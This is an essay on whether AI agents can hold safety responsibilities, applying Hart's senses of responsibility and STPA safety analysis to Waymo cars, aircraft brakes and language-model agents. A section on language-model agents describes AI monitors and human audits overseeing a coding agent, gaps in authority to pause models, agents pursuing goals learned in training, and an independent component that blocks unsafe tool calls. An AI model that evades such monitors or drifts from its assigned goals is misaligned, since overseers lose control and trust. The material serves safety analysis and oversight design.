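# Role responsibility and liability responsibility for AI agents in safety-critical systems

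## Hart's four senses of responsibility and the question they raise for AI agents

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished role responsibility from liability responsibility in a 1968 book. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a place or office, such as a ship captain's duty to keep the passengers safe. Liability responsibility means being properly subject to punishment, payment or blame for an outcome. A captain usually has both, since the person with the duty is also the person who goes to court if the ship sinks. For software the two seem to be separate, because safety engineers routinely give software safety duties, while courts and regulators look for a person or a firm to answer for its failures. This raises the question of whether an AI agent can coherently hold a safety duty if only people and firms are liable for its breach.

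An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or machinery without step-by-step human direction. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or damage the environment. A driverless taxi is both. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026, three driverless cars belonging to the company Waymo entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless judged the cars a hazard to the public because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. On 11 November it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, and the company then stopped its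 freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

It was the driving software's job to keep out of the closure, and there was no driver on board to do it instead, but the restriction fell on the company. Companies also answer for smaller breaches. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) explains that since 1 July 2026 California police have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to report the notice to the department, or 24 if the officer asks for a priority review. Waymo also pays its cars' parking fines, which came to $957,008 in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026.

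Engineers would describe the department, the company, the software and the car as parts of a control structure, which is the hierarchy of controllers, commands and feedback through which people try to keep a system safe. A controller may be a person, an organisation or a machine. In the hazard analysis method STPA, every controller has responsibilities, including software.

### The drunken sea captain

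Hart set out his classification in the postscript to *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He had written about responsibility for years, but Boxer (2014) notes in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* that he attempted a full treatment of what the word can mean only in this postscript. Hart begins with a story about a sea captain who is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. On his last voyage the captain gets drunk every night, and he is responsible for the loss of the ship and all the people on it. He is rumoured to be insane, but the doctors consider him responsible for his actions. The captain insists that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligence, and a civil court for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that the captain is still alive and is morally responsible for the deaths.

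The captain's responsibility for the people aboard is role responsibility. Boxer's chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility* gives Hart's definition, under which a person has role responsibility when they occupy a "distinctive place or office in a social organization" that carries duties to look after others or to advance the organisation's aims. Hart defines roles broadly. If two friends go mountaineering and agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role. But he uses the word "responsibilities" only for duties that are fairly complex and need attention over time.

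A captain who falls into a coma can have role responsibility without any of the other kinds. Suppose this happens in his cabin on a calm night, an hour before the mate finds him, and the ship sails on safely. He is still the captain and the ship's safety is still his job, but he has caused no harm, is liable for nothing, and can neither understand nor control anything while unconscious. Someone could object that his duties lapse when he loses his faculties, and the same objection could be made against any duty held by a machine.

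Causal responsibility is simpler, since "was responsible for" here means "caused". Boxer points out that the subject can be an object, an animal, an event or an omission as well as a person. The storm in Hart's story has only causal responsibility, as does the faulty gasket that makes a car break down in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*. An outcome can have several causes. Talbert (2016), in *Moral Responsibility*, supposes that a sober captain would have brought the ship through the storm, and that even the drunken one would have come home in better weather. The captain and the storm could then each fairly be called the cause, although only the captain could be to blame.

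The verdicts of the two courts are findings of liability responsibility, which Hart divides into a legal and a moral kind. A person is legally liable when they have broken a legal rule and so become subject, under other legal rules, to punishment, an order for compensation, or both. Moral liability means deserving blame for one's conduct or its results, and sometimes owing amends. *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* (Šimo, 2025) summarises Hart's view of how the conditions for the two kinds differ. The law can impose liability regardless of what a person intended, and even for what somebody else did, and it can hold children and people with mental impairments liable. Such rules may be unjust and still be law, but morality could not include them without changing a great deal.

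That flexibility means a person can be legally liable without being responsible in any of the other senses. Suppose a legal system made shipowners pay for any damage their ships do, without exception, and an infant inherited a ship. The infant would have no role on board, would have caused nothing, and could not know of the rule or follow it, but would still be liable. No comparable example exists for moral liability, because nobody thinks the infant deserves blame.

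When the doctors declare the captain responsible for his actions, they are speaking of capacity responsibility. Hart lists three abilities under this heading: understanding what law or morality requires, reasoning about it, and controlling one's conduct accordingly. Talbert illustrates the difference they make with a broken phone. A two-year-old who drops it has caused the damage, but blaming her would be out of place. Her seventeen-year-old brother, who smashes the phone on purpose because he is jealous of it, knows what he is doing and could have done otherwise. For capacity alone, take a sober adult passenger reading in her cabin while the ship sails safely. She is fit to answer for whatever she does, but she has no duties in running the ship, has caused no harm and is liable for none. (Boxer would add that every normal adult has a standing role as a moral agent, with the duty of keeping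 her own conduct in order. On that wider reading the passenger has a role too.)

Hart also uses the word in his story to say that the captain behaved irresponsibly and was in general not a responsible person. He explains this use through role responsibility, since a responsible person takes his duties seriously. Boxer thinks it is a separate sense, partly because the opposites differ. A person without a given duty is not responsible for the matter, while a person who has the duty and neglects it is irresponsible. If Boxer is right, anyone who calls a driverless car irresponsible for entering a construction site assumes that the car had a duty to stay out.

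### The primary sense

Hart calls liability the "primary sense" of responsibility and says the other three senses derive from it in various ways. He argues from the history of the word. To respond, like the Latin *respondere*, once meant to answer a charge, and a person who could not answer it faced punishment or blame. The two most prominent conditions for punishment or blame were having caused the harm and having normal capacities, so speakers came to call anyone who met either condition "responsible". They later extended the word to good outcomes and to causes that could not be punished or blamed, such as storms.

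Role responsibility fits this history less well, and Hart seems to have known it. In a passage reproduced in Spanish in *Dos tesis de H.L.A. Hart sobre responsabilidad y castigo* (Figueroa Rubio and Torres Ortega, 2018), he says that the connection is perhaps more indirect. A role holder is responsible in the primary sense only if he fails in the duties the role gives him. Figueroa Rubio and Torres Ortega point out that a role, a causal contribution or a capacity can be a ground for liability, but liability is not a ground for any of them. They defend Hart's ranking against the legal philosophers R.A. Duff and John Gardner, who reject it.

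The philosopher Nicole Vincent's scheme, as described by the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, keeps Hart's four concepts and adds virtue (being a responsible sort of person) and responsibility for outcomes. In her scheme, a person's capacity shapes what roles they can have and what we can trace to them as a cause. Role and cause together determine which outcomes they are responsible for, and those outcomes and their character then determine their liability, or what burden they should bear. Vincent sees little reason to call any one of these the true sense of responsibility. She disagrees with Hart less than it seems, since he is explaining how one word came to cover several ideas and she is explaining the order in which we reach a judgement. If liability comes last in that order, an AI agent could have a role without meeting the later conditions for liability.

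### Looking forward and looking back

Philosophers commonly distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility (*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, 2023). Forward-looking responsibility concerns what someone ought to do or attend to from now on, while backward-looking responsibility concerns what has happened and who should answer for it. Role responsibility is forward-looking, and causal and liability responsibility are backward-looking. Capacity fits neither category because people appeal to it as a condition in both.

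Verb tense helps somewhat to distinguish these senses. Hart observed that "she was responsible for it", said of a living person, normally means that she caused it, while "she is responsible for it" means that she is liable now. This is why he specifies that the captain in his example is still alive. But the present tense is also ambiguous, since it can describe a job, as in "the driving software is responsible for detecting closures", or assign liability, as in "the company is responsible for the damage".

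Role responsibility and liability responsibility are linked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a captain is responsible for the safety of the ship, so people will hold him responsible if it is wrecked. The usual justification is that he might have prevented the wreck by taking his duty more seriously. The link also runs the other way, because it is unfair to hold someone fully to account for a job that was beyond her from the start. Sometimes a person is liable without having failed in a duty. Someone who rents a car may owe part of the repair bill for an accident that was not her fault, because she accepted that risk in the contract.

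Safety engineers mostly assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, by deciding who or what must detect an obstacle, apply the brakes or warn the operator. Courts determine liability afterwards. As long as the same person has the task and faces the court, nobody needs to distinguish the two kinds of responsibility.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

With an AI agent in the job, the question becomes hard to avoid. Each of the following claims has something in its favour.

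(a) AI agents hold safety responsibilities.

(b) Whoever holds a responsibility can be liable for failing in it.

(c) AI agents cannot be liable.

Claim (a) reflects how engineers write. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies Hart's senses to AI-based safety-critical systems, represents responsibility with a formula in which the responsible actor may be a person, an institution or an AI-based system. The formula alone is weak evidence for the claim, because an AI system can be responsible in the causal sense. The responsibilities assigned in an STPA are better evidence, because they specify in advance what the software must do.

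Claim (b) is close to Hart's own account of why we call duties "responsibilities". Management usage is similar to Hart's. IISE's *Z94.15*, a glossary for industrial engineers, says that accepting an assignment "creates a liability" towards the person who gave it. Whether software can accept an assignment is a separate question. Still, (b) is stronger than most of what its supporters have written. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that we "tend" to hold people responsible when they fail in their duties.

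As for (c), California's notices, fines and permit restrictions all go to companies. No AI agent is legally liable under present law, but a legislature could change that. Whether any AI agent is morally liable is a separate question, which depends on whether AI agents have the capacities on Hart's list.

If an AI agent holds a responsibility, and every holder of a responsibility can be liable, then that AI agent can be liable, which contradicts (c). To be consistent, one must give up one of the claims or show that "responsibility" changes meaning between (a) and (b).

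Giving up (a) means saying that the Waymo software had a function but no duty. This could be called a task responsibility, a function assigned to an actor without any claim that the actor has a moral or legal duty to perform it. Hart's definition of role responsibility favours this view because it refers to a person who occupies an office. So does Herbert Fingarette's argument, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a psychopath who can never respond to blame is not a moral agent and should not be given responsibilities. Anyone who takes this view must still say who had the duty to keep the cars out of the closure. "Waymo" is an answer, but it doesn't tell an engineer which person or team should have done what.

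A defender of (a) and (c) can instead reject (b) and hold that some duties bind agents who will never be liable for breaking them. A nine-year-old whose parents ask her to watch her baby brother at the pool seems to have a real duty, though in most countries no criminal court could punish her for neglecting it. Critics will say that the example works only because her parents can still reproach her, and that reproach is a milder form of liability. It is unclear what would take the place of reproach for a machine.

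Rejecting (c) looks like the most radical course, though the law has done something similar with corporations. They puzzled lawyers because they had, in a well-known phrase of 1981, "no soul to damn, no body to kick", but they now pay fines. A statute could in principle make an AI agent liable too, but its drafters would have to specify what the agent would pay with and explain why the penalty would not simply fall on the firm behind it. A legislature cannot create moral liability, so anyone who rejects (c) in its moral form must argue that AI agents understand, reason and control their conduct in the way that blame requires.

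The remaining option is to accept all three sentences and deny that they conflict. On this view, "responsibility" in (a) has an engineering sense, meaning what a component must do for the system to stay safe, while in (b) it means a duty that someone can answer for. All three sentences can then be true. The engineering literature does not always separate these two senses. *What's my role?*, for example, defines role responsibility as covering tasks, duties and obligations alike. In practice this position is close to rejecting (a), since both deny that the software has a duty of the captain's kind. They differ over whether the engineer who wrote "the driving software is responsible for detecting closures" made a mistake or stated a truth in technical vocabulary, which a lawyer who finds that sentence in a safety file after an accident will need to know.

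## What a responsibility is in a STAMP control structure

STPA rests on STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson argues that the traditional focus on making parts more reliable and reducing human error is no longer enough, because in systems full of software, accidents also happen when every part works as designed. STAMP therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines keep a system safe by enforcing safety constraints, the conditions that must hold to prevent a hazard. An accident occurs when they fail to enforce these constraints.

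The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal for these sensors, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface, although no sensor, engine or computer had failed.

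An STPA has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and work out why a controller might give them. Responsibilities enter the analysis at the second step. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) reports that the aviation, defence and car industries use the method widely. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) also covers regulators, company procedures and online maps, where what is controlled is purely data.

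### The control loop

A control structure consists of loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands (Leveson and Thomas call them control actions) to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller contains a process model, which is its current picture of the process, such as whether an aircraft is on the ground, and a control algorithm, which selects commands based on that picture. A household thermostat, for example, stores a temperature reading, compares it with the target, switches the heating on and receives a new reading.

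Leveson and Thomas use the same scheme for people. Engineers usually call a pilot's process model a mental model, and the pilot's control algorithm consists of procedures and rules for making decisions. Leveson and Thomas also call the contents of any process model the controller's "beliefs", even though in a computer these may be only the values of variables. In this vocabulary, a computer has a false belief whenever a stored value does not match the world, for example when a car's software records that the car is in Park but it is in Reverse.

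The loops form a hierarchy. Air traffic control directs the flight crew, the crew direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation directs the brakes and other physical systems. The automation is therefore both a controller of the aircraft and a process that the crew control. A controller has authority over whatever is below it in the diagram, but this does not guarantee obedience. For example, pilots may disregard an air traffic control instruction when flight safety requires it.

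### From a hazard to eight responsibilities

Leveson and Thomas's main example is an airliner's wheel brakes. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, which could kill people or damage the aircraft. This could happen if the aircraft slows down too little after landing, after a rejected takeoff or while taxiing. Inverting that condition gives the safety constraint that the aircraft must start to decelerate within a set number of seconds of landing or rejecting a takeoff, and at no less than a set rate. The analysts can fill in the numbers later. The same method gives two more constraints. Uneven braking must not pull the aircraft off its path, and nothing may slow it during takeoff once it has passed V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff.

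These constraints specify what must be true of the aircraft, but not who or what must make it true. The engineers therefore choose the elements of the braking system and divide the work among them. Here the elements are the physical brakes, a computer called the Brake System Control Unit, and the flight crew. An STPA responsibility is what one element must do so that the elements together enforce the constraints, and the example has eight such responsibilities.

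| | Element | Responsibility | Constraint it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | Physical brakes | Decelerate the wheels on command | Slow down in time |
| R-2 | Brake computer | Actuate the brakes when the crew ask | Slow down in time |
| R-3 | Brake computer | Pulse the brakes in a skid | Stay on the path |
| R-4 | Brake computer | Automatically engage the brakes on landing or a rejected takeoff | Slow down in time |
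| R-5 | Flight crew | Decide when braking is needed | Slow down in time; no braking after V1 |
| R-6 | Flight crew | Decide whether to use automatic, normal or manual braking | Slow down in time |
| R-7 | Flight crew | Configure the computer for braking | Slow down in time |
| R-8 | Flight crew | Monitor braking and, in a malfunction, disable the computer and brake by hand | Slow down in time; stay on the path |

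Each responsibility then determines what else its holder needs. To pulse the brakes in a skid (R-3), the computer needs a command that applies and releases them. It also needs an entry in its process model for whether the aircraft is skidding, and a source for that entry. Leveson and Thomas suggest wheel speeds and data from the inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's own motion. Wheel speed alone could mislead, since a locked wheel reads zero even if the aircraft is still sliding. If the design lacked the right sensors, an engineer could see from the diagram that the computer had a responsibility it could not carry out. The missing sensors would also give a person an excuse for failing, but with a computer the only concern is that the aircraft might leave the runway.

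The engineers next ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller may withhold a command, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the example, one unsafe control action is that the computer gives no brake command while the aircraft rolls along the runway after landing with automatic braking armed. Leveson and Thomas describe how this could happen. While the computer is pulsing the brakes, the measured wheel speed may drop to zero for a moment. The computer then registers that the aircraft has stopped and gives no brake command. Carrying out R-3 has produced the reading that makes the computer fail at R-4, although every part is working. The engineers can turn the unsafe action into a constraint that the computer must give the brake command throughout the landing roll. They can then change how it handles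 a momentary zero.

Nothing in this derivation depends on whether the computer can understand a duty, or on who would pay for a crash.

### Deciding and monitoring

In the table, the brakes decelerate and the computer actuates, pulses and engages, but only the crew decide and monitor. This suggests that the machines have functions while the people have duties like the sea captain's, which would fit Hart's narrow use of the word "responsibilities".

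However, Leveson and Thomas define control the same way for people and machines. They write that control "involves making purposeful decisions to achieve goals", which they use to distinguish a command from feedback. A high temperature reading may trigger a controller to turn on a fan, but the sensor that sends the reading need not have a goal. The brake computer is a controller, so by this definition it makes purposeful decisions too. R-4 requires one, because the computer must determine whether the aircraft has landed before it brakes.

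The physical brakes control nothing in this structure, yet they have responsibility R-1. An element can therefore have an STPA responsibility without making decisions. Purposeful decisions only distinguish controllers from other elements, and mistakes about which element controls which usually matter little. Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will find the same problems when examining the feedback.

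The choice of verbs probably has more to do with rank in the hierarchy than with any difference between people and machines. The computer has the narrow job of braking when the aircraft lands. The crew have wider goals, such as avoiding a rough landing, and must supervise the computer to achieve them. Air traffic control has wider goals again. If designers put an AI agent in the crew's place, it would take over R-5 and R-8 with their verbs unchanged. (The US Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, refuses to call machine functions responsibilities.)

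### Leveson on blame

A table like this one lists who was supposed to do what, so it could help a prosecutor after an accident. But Leveson writes in the handbook that the goal of accident analysis is to learn why a loss occurred and make changes, rather than to find "someone or something to blame". She advises managers to ask "why" and not "who", and observes that those who look for a culprit usually pick someone as low in the organisation as possible.

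Leveson applies this advice to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. They increased the heat when it was already too high, did not respond to alarms and did not use the manual trip switches. In hindsight, she writes, this appears to give them major responsibility for the loss. But nobody had trained them to start up the plant, the automated control system gave them little or no help, and they had no information on how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the alarms were normal and the reactor was starting too slowly. They and the plant's designers believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid they were using to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had tested it again.

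In Hart's terms, Leveson accepts that the operators were among the causes and did not do everything their role required, but she does not blame them. Investigators who use CAST, the accident analysis method built on STAMP, try to find out why unsafe actions seemed reasonable at the time, according to MIT's summary of a 2024 analysis of a laboratory testing error. Leveson's reasons for not blaming operators are practical. She thinks that people must be able to report safety problems without fear, and that investigators tend to stop looking for causes once they settle on "human failure".

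Leveson holds that most losses involving software come from wrong or incomplete requirements, so an investigator who blames "software failure" has also stopped too early. Someone may still deserve blame under her account. For example, a court could accept all of her analysis of Moerdijk and still find the company liable.

### Authority and accountability

Leveson wants less blame, but she still wants people to be accountable. When the controllers are managers, departments or regulators, she adds three standard management requirements to the control loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the control actions assigned to it, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. For example, a manager responsible for a contractor's safety needs the power to instruct the contractor and has to report the results to someone higher up.

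Leveson also insists that specific responsibilities be assigned to particular people, because if everyone is responsible for safety, "then nobody is". The handbook has a diagram of an organisation in which four controllers of equal rank are supposed to coordinate a project, but no individual is responsible for doing so. She warns against pushing responsibility down to the lowest levels, where people know their own part of the system well but cannot see how it interacts with the rest.

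A brake computer could be accountable in a thin sense, since it can send fault signals to the crew and they can turn it off. But Leveson's chapter on safety management recommends measures that go well beyond feedback, such as evaluating employees on what they contribute to safety, rewarding their efforts, and appointing leaders who are passionate about preventing losses. These measures assume role responsibility in Hart's sense, because they make sense only for someone who can care about the job and about how others judge their work.

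STAMP also covers liability. Leveson and Thomas list insurance, the law and the courts among the social controls that can keep a system safe. A fine is then a way for one controller to influence another, and it works only if the second controller can respond. California's freeway restriction on Waymo fits this description, because the department acted on the company and the company could change its service and its software. So in STAMP, liability is a way to get some controllers to meet their responsibilities, but an element can have a responsibility even if liability can't influence it.

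### When the controller is a language-model agent

The designers of a brake computer can write its control algorithm and choose the variable that represents a skid, but the designers of an AI agent built on a large language model can do neither. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI controller may pursue goals it learned in training. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) distinguishes five levels of agency, from a fixed control law to an agent that creates its own control architecture and objectives while running. At the highest levels, a responsibility that engineers assigned during design may no longer match the agent's objectives.

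*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight function, a software engineer and the agent, which changes the company's code. Another part of the study uses a more detailed list of fifteen controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. The coding agent is not on this list because that part of the study treats it only as a process that others control.

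AI systems are responsible for much of the monitoring on this list, which was the crew's job in the braking example. One watches the agent's sessions and flags suspicious cases, another filters the flags and writes summaries, and a third reviews changes to the code. People approve unusual commands, audit a minority of the flagged cases and investigate serious alerts. The role descriptions mention authority only for people. Human auditors may escalate a case, and an executive-level safety officer may approve the internal use of a model before its full audit.

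Carlucci and colleagues found no one named in the developers' published safety frameworks or the relevant laws as responsible for maintaining the access policies, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, or reporting incidents. They found a controller with authority to expand a model's deployment but none with authority to cut it back. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, but an outsider cannot check.

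Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, separate what an agent must do from what ensures that it does. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts by moving events and emailing the people affected. They use an adapted form of STPA to derive two requirements. The agent must leave private information out of its emails unless the user allows it, and must promptly tell all attendees about a change.

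A language model may not follow such instructions, so the paper turns them into precise rules about data and tool calls, which a component independent of the agent should enforce. This component would intercept each tool call before it ran, block private data from emails, require a message to every attendee after a change, and ask the user about doubtful cases. The paper tests a formal model of this design with a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks of private data without the rules and found none with them.

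A plane crash is far more serious than a leaked appointment, and Doshi and colleagues say that safety-critical settings may call for agents with very limited autonomy, or none. But the same division of labour would suit an aircraft. Engineers could require an agent to brake in time and still have a simpler device brake if the agent did not.

Other analyses also include controllers besides the language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform safety analyses. Its controllers include the language model, a layer that validates the output, a gate that controls the export of reports, and an on-call engineer. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), the data scientists who modify the language models are also controllers.

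### What the analysis requires

The engineers in the braking example could drop the word "responsibility" and write that the computer must engage the brakes on landing for the aircraft to slow down in time. They could still derive the same commands, feedback and unsafe control actions. "Must" here means what it means in "the bolt must bear the load", which puts no obligation on the bolt. An analyst therefore needs only the concept of task responsibility, meaning a function without a duty, to carry out an STPA.

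This weakens STPA's support for the claim that AI agents hold safety responsibilities. The claim is true if it means that engineers assign these agents functions that safety depends on. But the physical brakes have a responsibility in that sense too, so STPA cannot show that an AI agent has the kind of duty a captain has.

The crew's entries in the table are also real duties, since pilots owe it to their passengers to monitor the brakes. But that duty comes from their job and from the law, and would exist even if no engineer had listed it. Leveson and Thomas note that the analysis itself treats people in the same way as other components.

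Role responsibility matters for the people who run the analysis and act on it. They have to choose the constraints, divide up the work, notice when a task is unassigned, and revise the assignments when the catalyst or the AI model changes. Leveson gives this work to people with authority and accountability, for reasons that would not apply to a brake computer. An STPA of a ship steered by an AI agent could show what the agent must detect and which commands it must give, but it could not show whether the agent had taken over any of the captain's duty.

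## Requirement, task or duty: what an AI controller is given

An engineer who wants a computer to brake an aircraft on landing can write this as a requirement, a task or a duty. An STPA gives the same result whichever word she picks, but each word implies something different about the computer and about who has failed if the aircraft runs off the runway. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives machines only requirements, while a group of engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York gives them tasks. Neither gives machines duties, and whether they are right depends on what it takes to hold a duty.

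### Hart's test

Hart's definition of role responsibility requires a person to hold a place in a social organisation, with specific duties that serve other people or the organisation's aims. Hart counts even a temporary assignment as a place, whether or not the person agreed to it.

Hart is stricter about which duties count as "responsibilities". An officer may order a soldier to present arms or to pick up a single piece of litter. The soldier then has a duty that comes with his role, but people would not normally call it one of his responsibilities. Hart is not sure why. His best guess, which Boxer quotes in Pulman's collection, is that responsibilities are "duties of a relatively complex or extensive kind". They cover an area that needs care or attention over a long period, whereas a brief duty to do one simple thing is only a duty. Boxer thinks this is about right, though she doubts that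 calling all duties responsibilities would do much harm.

By Hart's test, most entries in an STPA are too small to be responsibilities. "Decelerate the wheels on command" resembles the order to present arms, while "monitor braking and take over in a malfunction" is closer to a sphere of responsibility. Even a large job does not show that an AI agent has role responsibility, because the test only sorts duties by size and cannot establish whether the agent has any. A smoke detector samples the air in a hallway day and night for ten years, more steadily than any watchman could, yet it has no duties.

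### Seeing to it that the dog is fed

In *Responsibilities*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) distinguishes duties, which dictate actions, from responsibilities, which dictate results. He gives both the form "A ought to see to it that X". In a duty, X is that A does or refrains from a specific action. In a responsibility, X is a state of affairs that doesn't specify any action by A. If A is responsible for the dog being fed, A can feed it, a neighbour can feed it, or the dog can find its own food. X may also concern what other people do, as when a military commander must see to it that the troops attack. Goodin calls this a supervisory responsibility.

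In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (2014) applies the same idea to Hart's example of a ship's captain. He writes that the captain is responsible for getting the ship and the people on it safely to their destination, not just for trying to.

For Goodin, "seeing to it" that X happens involves at least three activities. A must satisfy himself that some process is under way that will bring X about, check now and then that it is still working, and change or replace it if it no longer looks likely to succeed. Someone responsible for feeding a dog who never checks whether it is hungry is irresponsible even if the dog eats well. A can choose how to do all this, and Goodin takes this discretion to be the crucial difference between a responsibility and a duty. When only one action will bring X about, A's responsibility amounts to a duty to perform that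 action, but only until another way becomes available.

Responsibilities concern results, so a person can also fulfil them more or less fully, whereas a person either does a duty or doesn't. Goodin distinguishes fixed targets, such as a fed dog, from ideals that people can approach but never reach. Engineers set both kinds of goal. "Start to decelerate within so many seconds" is a fixed target, and "keep the plant safe" is presumably an ideal, since the risk of an explosion never falls to zero.

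Goodin and the York group both call these responsibilities "task responsibilities". The York group means only a function that somebody has assigned, but Goodin means more by the term. His formula contains an "ought", and he thinks utilitarians must also give credit and blame if task responsibilities are to motivate anyone.

A machine could do part of what Goodin means by seeing to something, since it could monitor a process and replace one that was failing. But Goodin adds that a person has not truly done a duty unless she acted "consciously, intentionally and purposively", and he denies that someone acting on a posthypnotic suggestion meets this condition. Anyone who thinks that training an AI agent is more like hypnotising it than like giving it a reason will say that the agent merely produces the result rather than seeing to it.

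### Cane on authority

The legal scholar Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that responsibility in public, institutional roles rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. A government minister, for example, is responsible for her department because she has authority over it, even though she cannot read most of what it writes or meet most of the people who work there. If her responsibility extended only to what she could personally know and control, she would have very little.

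This seems to help the case for AI agents, because if mental capacity is not the basis of role responsibility, then lacking a mind might not rule an agent out. But Cane's claim is about why ministers are responsible for so much, and every minister has a mind. It does not follow that something without one could hold the office. (Height is not the basis of a minister's responsibility either, but every minister has some.)

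Cane also holds that his account has significant consequences for liability responsibility, which he divides into attribution, accountability and liability. For a minister, these come with the authority. Her officials act in her name, and she has to account to parliament for what they do. A government that gave authority to an AI agent would therefore have to decide to whom the agent's acts should be attributed and who would account for them. Cane's argument gives no reason to expect it to choose the agent for either.

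### Why the FAA gives systems only requirements

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) has seven guiding principles for bringing AI into aircraft. One is to avoid personification, which means treating AI as an algorithm or a computer and not as a human. System designers must separate human responsibilities from the requirements on systems and tools. Responsibility for meeting those requirements "rests with the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself".

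The FAA's first reason is that personification makes it unclear who is responsible for safe operation. When automation takes over something a human operator used to do, responsibility for it moves to the designer. Suppose a crew once had to brake by hand and a computer now does it. People who call braking the computer's responsibility may not notice that it has become the manufacturer's.

The second reason is that pilots need to understand how automation operates and how it malfunctions, which differs from how a person fails. A tired copilot slows down and makes slips that a captain can recognise, while a neural network may work perfectly until it receives one unusual input. The FAA wants pilots to understand that a system containing AI is not another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate". This is less obvious with a language model than with an autopilot, because a language model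 can discuss its decisions at length. The warning may therefore matter more for language models, since a fluent explanation need not describe what produced the decision.

In the FAA's vocabulary, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. It can affect the crew's responsibilities, but it takes no part in crew resource management, in which a crew shares information and divides up work. It may have "a degree of control authority" over some flight functions, but it is not accountable for anything. The designer and the maintainer are accountable, unless the law has assigned that responsibility elsewhere. The FAA also avoids speaking of trust in AI. It does not fully follow its own rule, because the roadmap defines AI as systems that "perceive" their environments and make decisions.

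"Requirement" is a technical term in aviation. Designers start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and part from them, and explain how the lower ones satisfy the higher. They cannot do this in the usual way with machine learning, because a neural network may consist of thousands of numerical weights that nobody can trace back to the requirements they serve. The FAA accepts that its existing software guidance does not cover this problem and calls for new assurance methods. Until such methods exist, designers can state a requirement for the system as a whole and test the result, but they are responsible for that result without being able to fully explain why the system will meet the requirement.

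The FAA labelled the roadmap "Version I" and planned to update it. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) repeats the principle, citing the roadmap, and extends it to automation in general. In the framework, the FAA tells designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", although it calls its own lowest category of automation "assistive". European regulators are less wary of such words. In its roadmap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects "human-AI teaming" this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050, according to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024).

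The 2025 framework also lists who is responsible for what. The manufacturer must design and produce systems that perform their intended function. The pilot must conduct the flight safely with those systems in the actual conditions, and a certificated operator, such as an airline, must support the pilot. A company that modifies a system can take over the manufacturer's responsibility. The automation has no responsibilities on this list, even in the category the FAA calls autonomous, where the pilot has no means of doing the task.

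### Why the York group gives them tasks

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, the York group (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) divides role responsibility into task responsibility, moral duties and legal duties. People and institutions can have all three, but the group allows AI systems to be called "responsible" in this sense only for tasks.

Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have no legal duties because no legal system treats one as a legal person. This describes current law, which some lawyers have proposed changing. They also argue that AI systems have no moral duties, because only moral agents have such duties and AI systems are not moral agents. Their reason is that AI systems do not act voluntarily, since they "cannot choose not to act as they do". Other philosophers reach the same conclusion by arguing that AI systems lack sentience, consciousness, understanding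 or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Porter and colleagues mention these arguments but rely on the one about voluntariness, which is open to dispute.

This argument must account for institutions, because a company has no single mind with which to choose. Porter and colleagues reply that a company's moral agency reduces to that of its members, who act voluntarily. An AI system has no members, and on this account the choices of its designers and operators are a reason to assign duties to them, not to the system.

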